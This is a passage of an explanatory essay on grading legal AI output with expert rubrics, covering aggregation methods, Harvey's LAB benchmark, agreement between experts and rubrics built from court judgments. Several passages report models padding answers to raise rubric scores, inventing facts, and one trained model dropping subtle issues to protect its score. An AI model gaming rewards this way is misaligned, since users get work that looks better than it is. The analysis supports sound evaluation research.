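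A criterion that every memo meets has no effect on the advantages. Rubrics with many easy criteria may explain some of the ties that Yang's team found when lawyers scored answers against rubrics. A project can easily find such criteria by having the model answer each task several times and checking which ones every answer meets.

### One verdict per criterion, or one overall score

With both formulas, the judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program then calculates the score. Gunjal and colleagues call this explicit aggregation. In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the answer and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gives a single score from 1 to 10.

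Explicit aggregation records the verdicts and weights behind a score, so if the lawyer thinks a memo's score is too high, she can find the criterion that the judge got wrong or the weight that she should have set lower. However, it can take much more computing, since sixteen answers to a task with 50 criteria need 800 verdicts instead of sixteen scores. Implicit aggregation spares her from choosing numerical weights and lets the judge consider problems that separate verdicts miss, such as a memo that states the notice period correctly on page one and contradicts itself on page three. But she can't tell how the judge arrived at its score.

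In Gunjal's experiments on medicine and science, implicit aggregation produced better models overall. The fixed weights of explicit aggregation gave more control but could be brittle. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reached a similar conclusion about grading. It compared five methods on student essays, two sets of biology tasks and a test of whether models comply with harmful requests. Giving the judge one rubric and asking for one score worked best, with an error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than baseline automated graders. Breaking the rubric into separate criteria consistently did worse than simpler methods.

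Neither study covered law, and a rubric for a long legal task can be far longer than the 7 to 20 items in Gunjal's. Dev's team suggests that scoring items separately may help when the list is long or the judge is a small model. A judge that has to cover 50 points with one number could plausibly overlook a few. For short rubrics, though, the evidence favours a single overall score unless someone needs to audit the result.

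### Harvey's benchmark and all-pass scoring

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) uses long rubrics and explicit verdicts. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with more than 75,000 criteria. Each task imitates how a partner assigns work to a junior lawyer. The model receives an instruction of about fifty words and a file of client documents, some of them irrelevant, and must produce finished work, such as a memo. Harvey published the code and part of the dataset, as LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) reported, and keeps other tasks private for testing.

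In one task, a partner asks for a report on the fictional $458 million purchase of a software company. The model has to search the company's contracts for change-of-control clauses, which give the other party certain rights if the company is sold. The documents include eight important contracts and material that may not matter, such as an annual report. Harvey's lawyers planted nine legal issues in them and wrote 57 criteria, between four and nine for each issue. Some criteria are simple, such as noticing that one licence stops being exclusive after the sale. Others require the model to add up the financial exposure across all the contracts or to reconcile conflicting definitions.

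Harvey says the similar tasks on which it trains its own model average about 50 criteria each. A model completes a LAB task only if it meets every criterion. Grupen's team argues that a report that finds eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the price or surface after the deal has closed. That fairly describes how a partner would see it, but the standard is hard to meet. If a model meets each criterion 95% of the time and the criteria are independent, it meets all 50 with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. At 98% per criterion, the probability is 36%.

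The marking has to be almost perfect too. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, a flawless memo passes all 50 criteria only 61% of the time. All-pass scoring also ignores weights. The fourth contract memo would fail for running over 800 words, just as the first would fail for advice that could get the client sued. A rubric for all-pass scoring should therefore leave out any criterion that a partner would accept a memo failing.

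Real models do better than the independence calculation predicts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran 28 of them on 120 private LAB tasks in July 2026, and 13 completed none. Its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) gives both rates for the four models that met more than 90% of the criteria. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from those rates.

| Model | Criterion pass rate | All-pass rate | All-pass rate expected from 50 independent criteria | Number of independent criteria that would give the actual rate |
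|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 93.6% | 14.2% | 3.7% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 28 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91.0% | 7.5% | 0.9% | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.1% | 5.0% | 0.5% | 29 |

Fable 5 completed 17 tasks. It would be expected to complete only four or five if its misses were independent of each other, which means that they cluster. It missed an average of about three criteria on a task with 50, so to miss none on 17 tasks, it must have missed a larger share on others. Some clustering presumably comes from differences in difficulty between tasks. Some must come from the way the rubrics group criteria around issues, because a model that never notices a clause also misses the criteria on its severity, its cost and the recommended response.

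For all four models, 50 criteria behaved like about 30 independent ones. The criterion pass rate therefore overstates how many separate things a model got right or wrong, and it gives an issue with nine criteria more than twice the influence of an issue with four. These estimates are rough, since a few tasks either way would change them. Artificial Analysis also pools the criteria of all tasks, which gives longer rubrics more influence on the criterion pass rate than on the all-pass rate. Even so, someone trying to raise the all-pass rate should look for issues the model misses altogether before working on scattered details.

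All-pass scoring is suited to deciding whether a lawyer can rely on the work, but it makes a poor reward by itself. If a model completes a given task in 7.5% of its attempts, a group of eight attempts has a 54% chance of containing no success, in which case it teaches the model nothing. Harvey instead trained its own model, Tenet, with a reward that combined the share of criteria met with the number of legal issues solved, and added a bonus for a perfect score. Counting issues partly corrects the imbalance between issues with many criteria and issues with few.

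### What a rubric cannot hold

An expert can list the errors she expects, but a model can invent facts in more ways than anyone could list. She could add the criterion "contains no invented facts", but a judge would need the whole client file to apply it, so it wouldn't be self-contained. Harvey's studies found that invented material was a main reason lawyers rejected one of two otherwise thorough answers. Artificial Analysis therefore added a separate check to the current version of its test, described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. One judge lists statements that the client's documents contradict or don't support, and a second judge tries to rebut each objection. The task scores zero if the second judge can't rebut a serious objection.

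This check changes the ranking considerably. In Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, whose scores are not comparable with those from July, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 meets 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top fifteen. But it averages 1.68 serious inventions per task, and its final score is 8.9%. OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 meets 94.4% of the criteria, averages 0.03 serious inventions per task, and scores 20.8%. A client would have good reason to prefer Astra, but the rubric alone would rank Muse Spark higher. The added check covers only the client's documents, so it doesn't test whether the memo states the law correctly.

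An answer can even lose points for a merit that the expert didn't foresee. The New Hampshire rubric rewards arguing that the court should dismiss the charge on free-speech grounds, and it treats any mention of other defences, such as suppressing evidence, as critically detrimental. The expert may have had good reasons for this, but a defence lawyer who made a sound argument of that kind would lose points. Reviewers can catch such cases only if they think of the alternative themselves.

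Separate criteria can miss qualities of the memo as a whole. A memo can meet every criterion in the table above and still leave the thirty-day warning until the last page, or make several true statements that don't support its conclusion. The lawyer could require the warning to appear in the first paragraph, but this would replace her judgment about what to emphasize with a rule that is sometimes wrong. Most criteria reward the presence of something, so adding material is usually the safest way to raise the score. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges with the rubric preferred the answers of a model trained on rubrics, while judges without it preferred the original model's answers.

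The hardest thing to put in a rubric is an opinion on which good lawyers differ. Suppose the lawyer believes, after weighing the delays, that they amount to a material breach. If she writes the criterion "states that the breach is material", readers would easily agree on whether a memo meets it, but a second expert could reasonably reject the criterion as wrong. If she requires only that the memo acknowledge doubt about whether the breach is material, a memo that gives a well-supported view gets no more credit than one that only notes the doubt.

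## Measuring whether experts agree, and what to do when they do not

If one lawyer writes a rubric criterion that an equally good lawyer would reject, the model learns one person's opinion as settled law. A project team can find such criteria only by having more than one expert do the same work. The team then has to judge whether the experts agree often enough for their marks to be useful, and decide what to do where they differ.

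### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two lawyers mark the same 200 criteria, and each marks 140 of them, or 70%, as met. They both choose "met" for 123 criteria and "not met" for 43, so they agree on 166, or 83%. This overstates how much their judgements have in common, because two people who marked 70% of criteria as met at random would also agree quite often. Both would choose "met" 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and "not met" 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, which makes 58% in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining gap, from 58% to 100%, that the lawyers close:

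kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.60

Kappa is less stable when nearly all the verdicts are the same. If each lawyer marks 190 of the 200 criteria as met, chance agreement is 90.5%, so agreeing on 92% gives a kappa of only 0.16. If they agreed on two more failures, kappa would rise to 0.37.

Medical studies often report macro F1 instead. It treats one grader's verdicts as the right answers and the other's as predictions, computes an accuracy score (F1) for "met" and another for "not met", and averages the two so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. For the two lawyers marking 70% as met, the scores are 2 × 123 / (2 × 123 + 34) = 0.88 and 2 × 43 / (2 × 43 + 34) = 0.72, which average 0.80. When both graders mark the same share of criteria as met, macro F1 equals (1 + kappa) / 2. Chance agreement therefore gives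 a macro F1 of 0.5, and readers can roughly convert one measure into the other.

### How often professionals agree

The two lawyers' kappa is close to the 0.589 that Akyürek and colleagues found on PRBench. In that study, two experts marked answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 101 tasks. Yet independent experts had accepted 93.9% of PRBench's criteria.

Both results can be true because accepting a criterion differs from applying it. Two lawyers may agree that a memo should say the late deliveries may not amount to a material breach. If the memo says "the supplier will no doubt contest materiality", one lawyer may count this as stating the doubt, while the other reads it as dismissing a weak argument. The 93.9% is also not corrected for chance, and kappa can't be used to correct it, because the author of a rubric has presumably accepted all her own criteria. Chance agreement with a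 reviewer who accepts 93.9% of them is then also 93.9%, so kappa is zero however good the criteria are.

A kappa of 0.589 leaves a good deal of disagreement in each score. The median legal rubric in PRBench has 17 criteria. If the experts agree on 83% of them, they differ on about three per answer. If those differences were independent, the experts would mark all 17 alike on only 4% of answers, which is a problem for all-pass scoring.

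Physicians agreed less in OpenAI's HealthBench. In one part of it, 186 physicians graded answers on 34 criteria that many conversations shared, such as those on emergency referrals. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses the resulting 60,896 grades, which cover 29,511 pairs of an answer and a criterion. Most pairs had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Since 77% of all grades were "met", chance alone would produce disagreement on about 35% of pairs, which puts kappa at roughly 0.36.

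Disagreement varied somewhat by theme. Of the seven themes, physicians disagreed most often about whether an answer sought the context it needed (30.0% of cases) and least often about hedging (19.2%). They disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across themes, which corresponds to a kappa between about 0.14 and 0.46. Shared criteria have to fit many conversations, so they are probably harder to apply than PRBench's, which refer to a particular case or deadline. Low agreement is also common in medicine generally. Borgohain and Mariathas cite trials of the DSM-5, a psychiatric manual, in which clinicians using structured criteria to diagnose major depression reached a kappa of 0.28.

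Experts find it no easier to agree when they compare finished work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Graders gave a score of 1 if they preferred the model's work, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders was 1 minus the difference between their scores. It averaged 70.8% between human graders and 65.7% between a human and OpenAI's automated grader, which was based on GPT-5.

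Patwardhan and colleagues did not report kappa, on the grounds that the three scores are ordered, but experts would still agree some of the time by chance. If models win half the comparisons and there are no ties, random verdicts agree 50% of the time, and 70.8% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. The researchers found that agreement was highest for the weakest models and attributed this to these models' work being easier to tell from a human's. That is plausible, but some of the effect may come from chance agreement, which rises when one side wins most comparisons. GPT-4o beat the human expert only 12.5% of the time, and random verdicts in that proportion, again ignoring ties, would agree 78% of the time. When other experts rated a set of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the new ratings favoured the model's work.

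### What expert agreement means for a judge

Several language models agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. In PRBench, GPT-4.1 had an average kappa of 0.605 with the two experts and o4-mini had 0.603, slightly above the experts' 0.589 with each other, though Claude Haiku 4.5 had only 0.535. On HealthBench's physician grades, OpenAI reported a macro F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries of medical information, repeated the check on 3,000 cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B and 0.672 for the physicians. But a newer model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.62, below the average physician's 0.65, although it beat that average in three of the seven themes.

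These comparisons can't distinguish very well between a good judge and an excellent one. Suppose each expert gets 90.6% of criteria right and their mistakes are independent. Two experts then agree on 83% of criteria, and a judge as accurate as the experts also agrees with each of them on 83%. A perfect judge would agree with each expert on only 90.6%, because the experts make mistakes. Improving a judge from expert accuracy to perfection therefore raises agreement by less than eight percentage points, while the margin of error with a sample of 100 criteria is about seven points in either direction.

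A judge can also agree with experts more than they agree with one another and still be wrong. Suppose 60% of physicians hold an outdated view about a drug and the other 40% hold the correct one. Two random physicians agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A judge that always gives the outdated view agrees with a random physician 60% of the time, while one that always gives the correct view agrees only 40% of the time. A project that picked its judge by agreement with physicians would pick the wrong one on this question. It would do better to test judges separately on criteria with verifiable answers, such as whether the memo gives the notice period in the contract, and to read the judge's reasons on the cases that divide the experts.

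### Error, missing context and difference of opinion

A project needs to know why its experts disagree before choosing a remedy. Two lawyers may disagree because one overlooked a sentence, or because the task left out a fact, such as which state's law governs the contract, and each assumed a different one. They may also have read everything, assumed the same facts and still reached different views, in which case the standard itself is contested. Lawyers, auditors and tax preparers all have disagreements of this last kind. A few inexpensive checks help tell the causes apart.

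| Cause | The same expert marks the answer again weeks later | Someone supplies the missing fact | The experts' written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | She often changes her verdict | No effect | One overlooks or misreads part of the answer |
| Missing context | She usually repeats her verdict | The experts converge | They rest on different assumptions |
| Difference of opinion | She usually repeats her verdict | The experts still differ | They weigh the same facts differently |

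Having each expert mark some answers twice gives a rough estimate of how much disagreement comes from slips. Suppose experts contradict themselves on 10% of criteria and disagree with each other on 17%. If s is the share of criteria on which their settled views differ, then 0.17 = 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s), which makes s about 9%. The rest of the disagreement comes from slips. A consistently harsh lawyer is easier to spot, because she marks a smaller share of criteria as met than her colleagues do on similar answers.

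Differences in strictness between physicians contributed little to disagreement in HealthBench, so training them to be equally strict would have barely reduced it. Differences in how readily physicians marked a criterion as met explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

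Missing context better explained the disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. When information was missing or ambiguously phrased, graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the only uncertainty was genuine medical ambiguity. Graders could agree despite medical ambiguity because they only had to decide whether an answer met a criterion. Two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer described both options.

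These labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest probably comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, but Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypical cells repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### Settling a disagreement

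When a task is missing context, the project should add the missing fact or a criterion that rewards asking for it. Combining the experts' verdicts cannot solve the problem, because a vote between lawyers who assumed New York law and lawyers who assumed English law only shows which assumption was more popular.

A majority vote works well against occasional mistakes. If three experts are each right on 90.6% of criteria and make independent mistakes, their majority is right on 97.5%. But a vote doesn't correct a mistake that most of the voters share. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether GPT-5.6's replies to people in distress endorsed the person's own interpretation of events, which can make a conflict worse. A majority of lay raters noticed only 60% of the cases that two clinically trained raters had both identified. Professionals overlook less in their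 own field, but a panel of litigators could still miss the same tax problem in a settlement.

Voting also needs at least three graders, which is expensive. A project can save money by having two experts mark everything and calling in a third only when the first two disagree. The result is the same as a three-way vote, because the third vote can't change the outcome when the other two agree. For the 200 criteria in the first example, this takes 434 verdicts instead of 600.

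When two experts disagree, a senior arbiter can read their reasons and decide, which should be more accurate than adding another blind vote. On matters of opinion, though, her view becomes the standard, and that standard may change when someone replaces her. Higher agreement after arbitration doesn't show that she was right. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, two physicians agreed with each other at a macro F1 of 0.756 across 911 items. The final, adjudicated verdicts agreed with the two physicians' at 0.858 and 0.898, an average of 0.878, which is exactly halfway between 0.756 and perfect agreement. Tossing a coin to settle each split would be expected to give about the same result.

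A fairer test compares each expert's verdicts with a reference that excludes them. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 answers without seeing one another's verdicts. The researchers then compared each physician's verdicts with those of the other two, using a fourth physician's verdict where those two disagreed.

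Experts can also discuss their differences until they agree. This quickly resolves slips, because one lawyer can point to the sentence that the other missed, and the experts often find that a criterion needs rewriting. Discussion is less suitable for differences of opinion, where the more senior or more stubborn lawyer may get her way. The experts should record their verdicts before they talk, because agreement afterwards is 100% by design and a kappa calculated from it would be meaningless.

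### Keeping the spread of opinions

A project can keep the proportion of experts on each side instead of forcing a single verdict. If three of five lawyers mark a criterion as met, the answer scores 0.6 on that criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas favour preserving the full set of verdicts, because evaluators can then distinguish a model that got something wrong from one that agreed with a minority of physicians. Most research on learning from such labels concerns subjective matters like toxicity and sentiment, so its value for professional work is less certain.

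GRPO can destroy this information during training because it scales small gaps in reward up to the size of large ones. Suppose 60% of lawyers accept the view that the breach is material and 40% accept the opposite view. The model writes two memos, one for each side, which earn 0.6 and 0.4 on this point. Their advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if every lawyer had taken the first side. The model so learns to give the majority view every time, as it would from a simple vote. Without the scaling, training would still favor the majority view, but less strongly.

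### Dropping what the graders dispute

It may be better not to train on unreliable verdicts. The experiments on this use disagreement between model judges, or within one judge, so they are only indirect evidence about experts.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained a small model on medical questions with two judges. Averaging the judges' scores gave a HealthBench result of 0.307, between the results from training with each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). The result rose to 0.347 when the team also neutralised the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges differed most, by giving each the average reward of its group. The best share to neutralise was hard to predict. On a subset of 1,000 questions, neutralising none gave 0.314, 2% gave 0.273, 5% gave 0.330 and 14% gave 0.251, which was worse than the untrained model. This uneven pattern suggests that luck in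 individual training runs played some part. On science questions, the improvement over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR²*, dropped criteria instead of answers. Their judge marked sixteen answers to each task five times on every criterion. If its verdict on the same answer keeps changing, an apparent difference between two answers may be noise. With K verdicts per answer, the share of variation in the average verdicts that reflects real differences is

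reliability = Kφ / (1 + (K − 1)φ)

where φ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same answer. With five verdicts, φ has to be at least 1/6 for half the variation to be real. The team dropped a criterion when it was too unlikely to reach that level. The larger of its two models then scored 52.2% on the easier PRBench tasks, compared with 47.5% when it trained on every criterion, also with five verdicts each. On HealthBench it scored 74.3%, up from 69.7%. The gain therefore came from dropping criteria and not from marking them more often.

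Stable verdicts can still be wrong. When Yin's team made the judge always choose its most probable next word, its verdicts became more repeatable, but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. Dropping items that judges disagree on also has a drawback that average scores may not show. Liu and colleagues warn that it could remove cases where one judge has correctly noticed a safety problem that the other missed. The same could happen with lawyers. In the contract memo, whether the breach is material is the most disputable point and also one of the most important to the client. Yin's method lets developers protect chosen criteria from removal, which seems wise for any criterion covering mistakes that could get the client sued.

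### Rewarding an answer that states the dispute

When experts have a real difference of opinion, they can often still agree on how an answer should handle it. PRBench has a category of criteria for this called "Handling Uncertainty", which covers stating assumptions, asking about unclear facts and explaining how the law would apply in alternative scenarios.

The contracts lawyer can write two criteria so that a well-argued memo earns more credit than one that only notes the doubt. One gives 6 points for stating that a court could go either way on whether the breach is material. The other gives 8 points for taking a position and supporting it with at least two facts from the client's file. A memo that only notes the doubt gets 6 of the 14 points, and one that argues for a view without admitting any doubt gets 8. Lawyers who disagree about whether the breach is material could still agree on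 each memo's score. The rubric should also penalise raising doubt about points that are clear, such as whether the contract requires notice, or the model may learn to hedge everything.

The HealthBench results offer some indirect support for this approach, since physicians disagreed least often about hedging, and no more often than usual where the medicine itself was uncertain. But if nine out of ten lawyers would call the breach material, the client would want to know that, and a rubric that gives equal credit to both views leaves it out. The lawyer could require the memo to say which view is more likely to prevail, but then she needs good evidence of what most lawyers, or most courts, would decide.

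## Defining good legal work

When the contracts lawyer marks a memo on late deliveries, she can check the notice period against the contract, but she has to judge whether the breach is material. If two lawyers disagree about the notice period, one of them has made a mistake, but both may have done their job well if they disagree about the breach. A project that trains on legal work has to know which criteria can be checked and which require judgment.

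### The parts that have an answer

Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, use the term "bound determinations" for legal questions that leave no room for competing interpretations. Their main example is deadlines. They cite figures from Oregon's Professional Liability Fund in which missed deadlines account for 28% of malpractice claims and 34% of damages.

Deadlines in German law follow a few fixed rules. Suppose a client receives a letter on 31 January 2026 and has one month to respond. The period starts the next day and would end on 31 February, but that day doesn't exist, so it ends on 28 February. Because that is a Saturday, the client has until Monday 2 March. A program can easily check this date, and Heydari and Leowald propose training models on rewards from checks like this, though they haven't yet tested the idea. Someone would still have to translate the statute into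 code correctly and decide when the letter legally arrived.

Software can check citations too. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) had a language model summarise Italian tax judgments, then used a parser to delete any legal reference that didn't appear in the original judgment. This catches invented cases, but it would miss a real case cited for a point it doesn't support.

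Some legal questions look like matters of opinion but can be answered by following references from one law to another. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) collects 876 questions that South Korea's fire agency had answered officially. One question was whether an open-air corridor counts towards a building's floor area. The fire-safety decree takes its definition of floor area from a building decree, which specifies how to measure it.

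| Part of the work | What can settle it | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Date arithmetic | When the period began, if the parties dispute it |
| Cited case | A search for the case | Whether it supports the point |
| Presence of a clause | The contract's text | Whether other wording has the same effect |
| Steps of a legal test | A list of the required steps | Whether the reasoning at each step is right |
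| Meaning of a vague term | A close precedent, if there is one | Everything that no court has weighed |
| Strategy | Nothing beforehand | How the other side and the judge will react |
| Advice suited to the client | The client's instructions | How much risk she will really accept |
| House style | The firm's own rules | Whether another firm would want the same |

Jurisdiction affects most of these rows, so a request should make clear which law governs. House style is easy to grade once a firm writes it down, but a model trained on one firm's style may annoy lawyers at another firm.

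### Whether hard cases have right answers

Whether the remaining disagreement counts as noise depends on an old dispute in legal philosophy. H.L.A. Hart argued in 1961 that a general rule has a core of settled meaning and a penumbra of doubt, where judges have to use discretion. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to toy cars or to a tank that serves as a war memorial. Two lawyers who disagree about the tank may therefore both understand the law correctly.

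Ronald Dworkin replied that even hard cases have a right answer in principle, which judges can find by interpreting the law in light of the values that justify it. On his view, at least one of the two lawyers is mistaken, so their disagreement is noise. But the people running a project can't look up the right answer to find out who is wrong.

The legal realists doubted that rules determine the outcome of hard cases. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1881 that political theories, intuitions about policy and even judges' prejudices did more than logic to shape the law. The realists' view suggests that good legal advice predicts what a particular court will do, and later rulings can confirm or refute that prediction. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) recounts that critical legal scholars went further and described law as a political practice whose outcomes reflect existing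 power. If they are right, using a rubric to enforce the majority reading means taking a political side.

A project does not need to settle this dispute. The client who wants to end her supply contract mainly needs to know what a court would probably decide. Dworkin's right answer would help her little if the court did not reach it. Hart's distinction is the most practical for writing rubrics because it separates criteria that should have one answer from those on which good lawyers may differ.

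The line between the two moves as courts decide cases. Heydari and Leowald imagine a court that bans a moped from the park because it is motorised and fast enough to endanger pedestrians. A later court must treat a motorised scooter the same way, but it can still decide either way about an ambulance, since no earlier court has considered an emergency. Courts can also reopen a question. One American appeals court relied on an earlier ruling about a construction platform to hold that a dredge was not a "vessel", but the Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005. A rubric based on the appeals court's ruling would have penalised the argument that the Supreme Court later accepted.

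### Disagreement that is mostly error

Lawyers often disagree even about questions that have an answer. In American litigation, each side must hand over the documents that the other side has validly requested, and lawyers decide which documents fit the request. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) cites two studies of such decisions. Pairs of review teams agreed on 66% to 85% of documents in one study and 70% to 76% in the other. Some commentators concluded that whether a document fits a request is a matter of opinion.

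Grossman and Cormack tested this using a 2009 exercise with mock lawsuits. Reviewers marked documents as responsive or not, the participating teams appealed some of the decisions, and a senior lawyer ruled on the appeals, overturning 28.8% of the "responsive" decisions and 2.6% of the others. Grossman and Cormack read a random sample of the reversals and judged fewer than 10% to be arguable and the rest to be clear mistakes by one side or the other. The true share of arguable cases may be higher, because teams had more reason to appeal decisions that were clearly wrong and because the two researchers classified the documents themselves.

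They also showed that low agreement does not prove that a question has no answer. Eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, judged by eye which of 25 drawings of the letter T were taller than they were wide. Height and width always differed by more than 5%. Some pairs of people agreed on as few as 12% of the letters, and individual accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%.

Interpretation is harder to label consistently. *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) measured how well annotators agreed on the types of argument that judges used. It reports Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but also works for numerical scores and for more than two graders:

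alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

In two rounds of annotation, agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.68 and 0.80 for arguments from a law's history, but 0.54 and 0.28 for arguments from its wording. The study attributes the low figures mainly to the concepts themselves. Almost any legal argument refers to wording at some point, so graders would probably disagree more over a criterion such as "argues from the text of the clause" than over "cites the earlier draft of the clause".

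### Examiners and models on the Thai bar exam

Lawyers can also agree completely about the law and still disagree about the quality of an answer. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three examiners marked the same fifteen answers to a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners had written the exam's three questions and the model answers. Twenty-six language models marked the same answers using the same materials.

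On two of the questions, the official grading rules covered what the candidates had done. The examiners' alpha on those ten answers was 0.75, the same as that of three leading models. The remaining question was about when a company is bound towards outsiders who acted in good faith. Three candidates reached the right conclusion without naming the section of the code that contains the good-faith exception. The rules give 0 or 1 out of 10 for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't cover a missing citation. One examiner gave these answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. Alpha for the whole question was −0.34, so the examiners' scores for the same answer differed by more than scores drawn at random from the question would.

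The strict examiner was not unusually harsh on the other twelve answers, averaging 5.5 against the colleagues' 6.3 and 6.1. All three knew which section was missing and agreed that the conclusion was correct. They disagreed about how heavily to penalize a lawyer for not citing her authority, which would be an open question even if every legal case had a right answer.

The models' scores were mostly closer to those of the lenient examiners. Akarajaradwong and colleagues count 22 of the 26 models as close to the majority reading and none as consistently matching the strict one. That count is generous, since it includes any model that gave the three answers an average of at least 5. Only 16 models averaged between 6 and 8, and several of the leading ones rated the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that no examiner had chosen for the answer the study describes in detail. The evidence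 is also limited to three answers and one dissenting examiner. But it is a real example of how choosing a judge by its agreement with experts favours the majority view. A model trained on such a judge's scores could learn that it doesn't need to name the decisive section.

Other research suggests that models also avoid taking sides. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three people and a range of models chose between two positions or answered "Unknown/Hard to Say". For most models, the most common mismatch was that a person took a side and the model didn't. When models do take a side, their answer can vary from one attempt to the next. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) found this in leading models of the time, using 500 difficult questions. A strong model's opinion is therefore a poor way to break a tie between two lawyers.

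### Rubrics based on court judgments

One way to avoid such ties is to let a court decide. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turned 24,406 Korean judgments into rubrics, a collection called LEGIT. A language model broke each judgment into a tree of issues. In one case, a family claims on a life insurance policy, and the court has to decide whether the death was an insured accident. That depends on whether its cause was sudden, fortuitous and external, which in turn depends on whether the man choked or had an existing illness. An answer earns 5 points for predicting the court's order, up to 2 for raising the issues the court considered and up to 3 for resolving them as the court did.

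Two groups of lawyers marked models' answers to 44 of these problems and reached an alpha of 0.87. The rubric produces this agreement by having the lawyers check whether an answer says what the court said, rather than decide for themselves whether the death was an accident. The high alpha therefore shows that the criteria are clear, but not that the lawyers would have decided the cases alike. Alpha is also higher when answers vary more in quality, and these came from twelve models of very different ability. When models marked the answers, the better ones' scores had an alpha of 0.62 to 0.74 with the lawyers'. An error analysis of one of these models found that it was too lenient and gave credit for legal concepts that resembled the right one.

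Lee and colleagues also used the score as a reward to train a small model. Its predictions improved, but it raised fewer of the relevant issues. They suggest that the model learned to avoid subtle issues that might lead it to the wrong order. The scoring makes this plausible. In a case with five issues, raising one and getting it wrong earns 0.4 points, but if raising it also lowers the chance of predicting the correct order by more than 8 percentage points, the model scores higher on average by leaving it out. But a client would usually want to hear about a doubtful issue even if it doesn't change the lawyer's prediction.

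Lawyers can also reach agreement without a court by setting common rules before they write the rubrics. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *LexRubric* for 649 Chinese legal tasks, most based on questions from real users. The experts first agreed on standards for recurring situations, such as missing facts, urgent deadlines and uncertain law. Several experts then wrote candidate rubrics for each task, and the team merged them. Annotating 872 tasks cost about $154,000, or $177 each.

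One of these tasks shows how a rubric can prevent the Thai examiners' dispute. A car's owner has mortgaged it, pledged it to someone else and left a repair bill unpaid, and the answer must say which creditor gets paid first. The rubric has separate criteria for ranking the creditors and for citing the relevant articles of the Civil Code. An answer with the right ranking but no article numbers got nothing for citations but still earned 26 points, because the omission didn't affect its marks for the ranking. Experts may still disagree about the weights, but the rubric sets how many points an answer loses for an omission.

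Chen's team had three legal experts mark six models' answers to 50 tasks and compared their verdicts with those of a judge model. The judge agreed with each expert on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures don't measure how well the experts agreed with one another, and they can't be compared directly with LEGIT's alpha, which is based on total scores, where errors on single criteria can cancel out. Marking each criterion separately probably improved agreement. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025) found that reviewers' agreement on correctness rose by 11% when they marked an answer point by point instead of giving it an overall score.

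### What court judgments leave out

Court judgments cover a small and unusual part of legal work. Lee and colleagues kept only cases where the law dictates the court's order, which excludes matters such as the length of a prison sentence. They also extracted the facts from finished judgments, after the court had decided which facts mattered, whereas a lawyer with a new client has to work that out herself.

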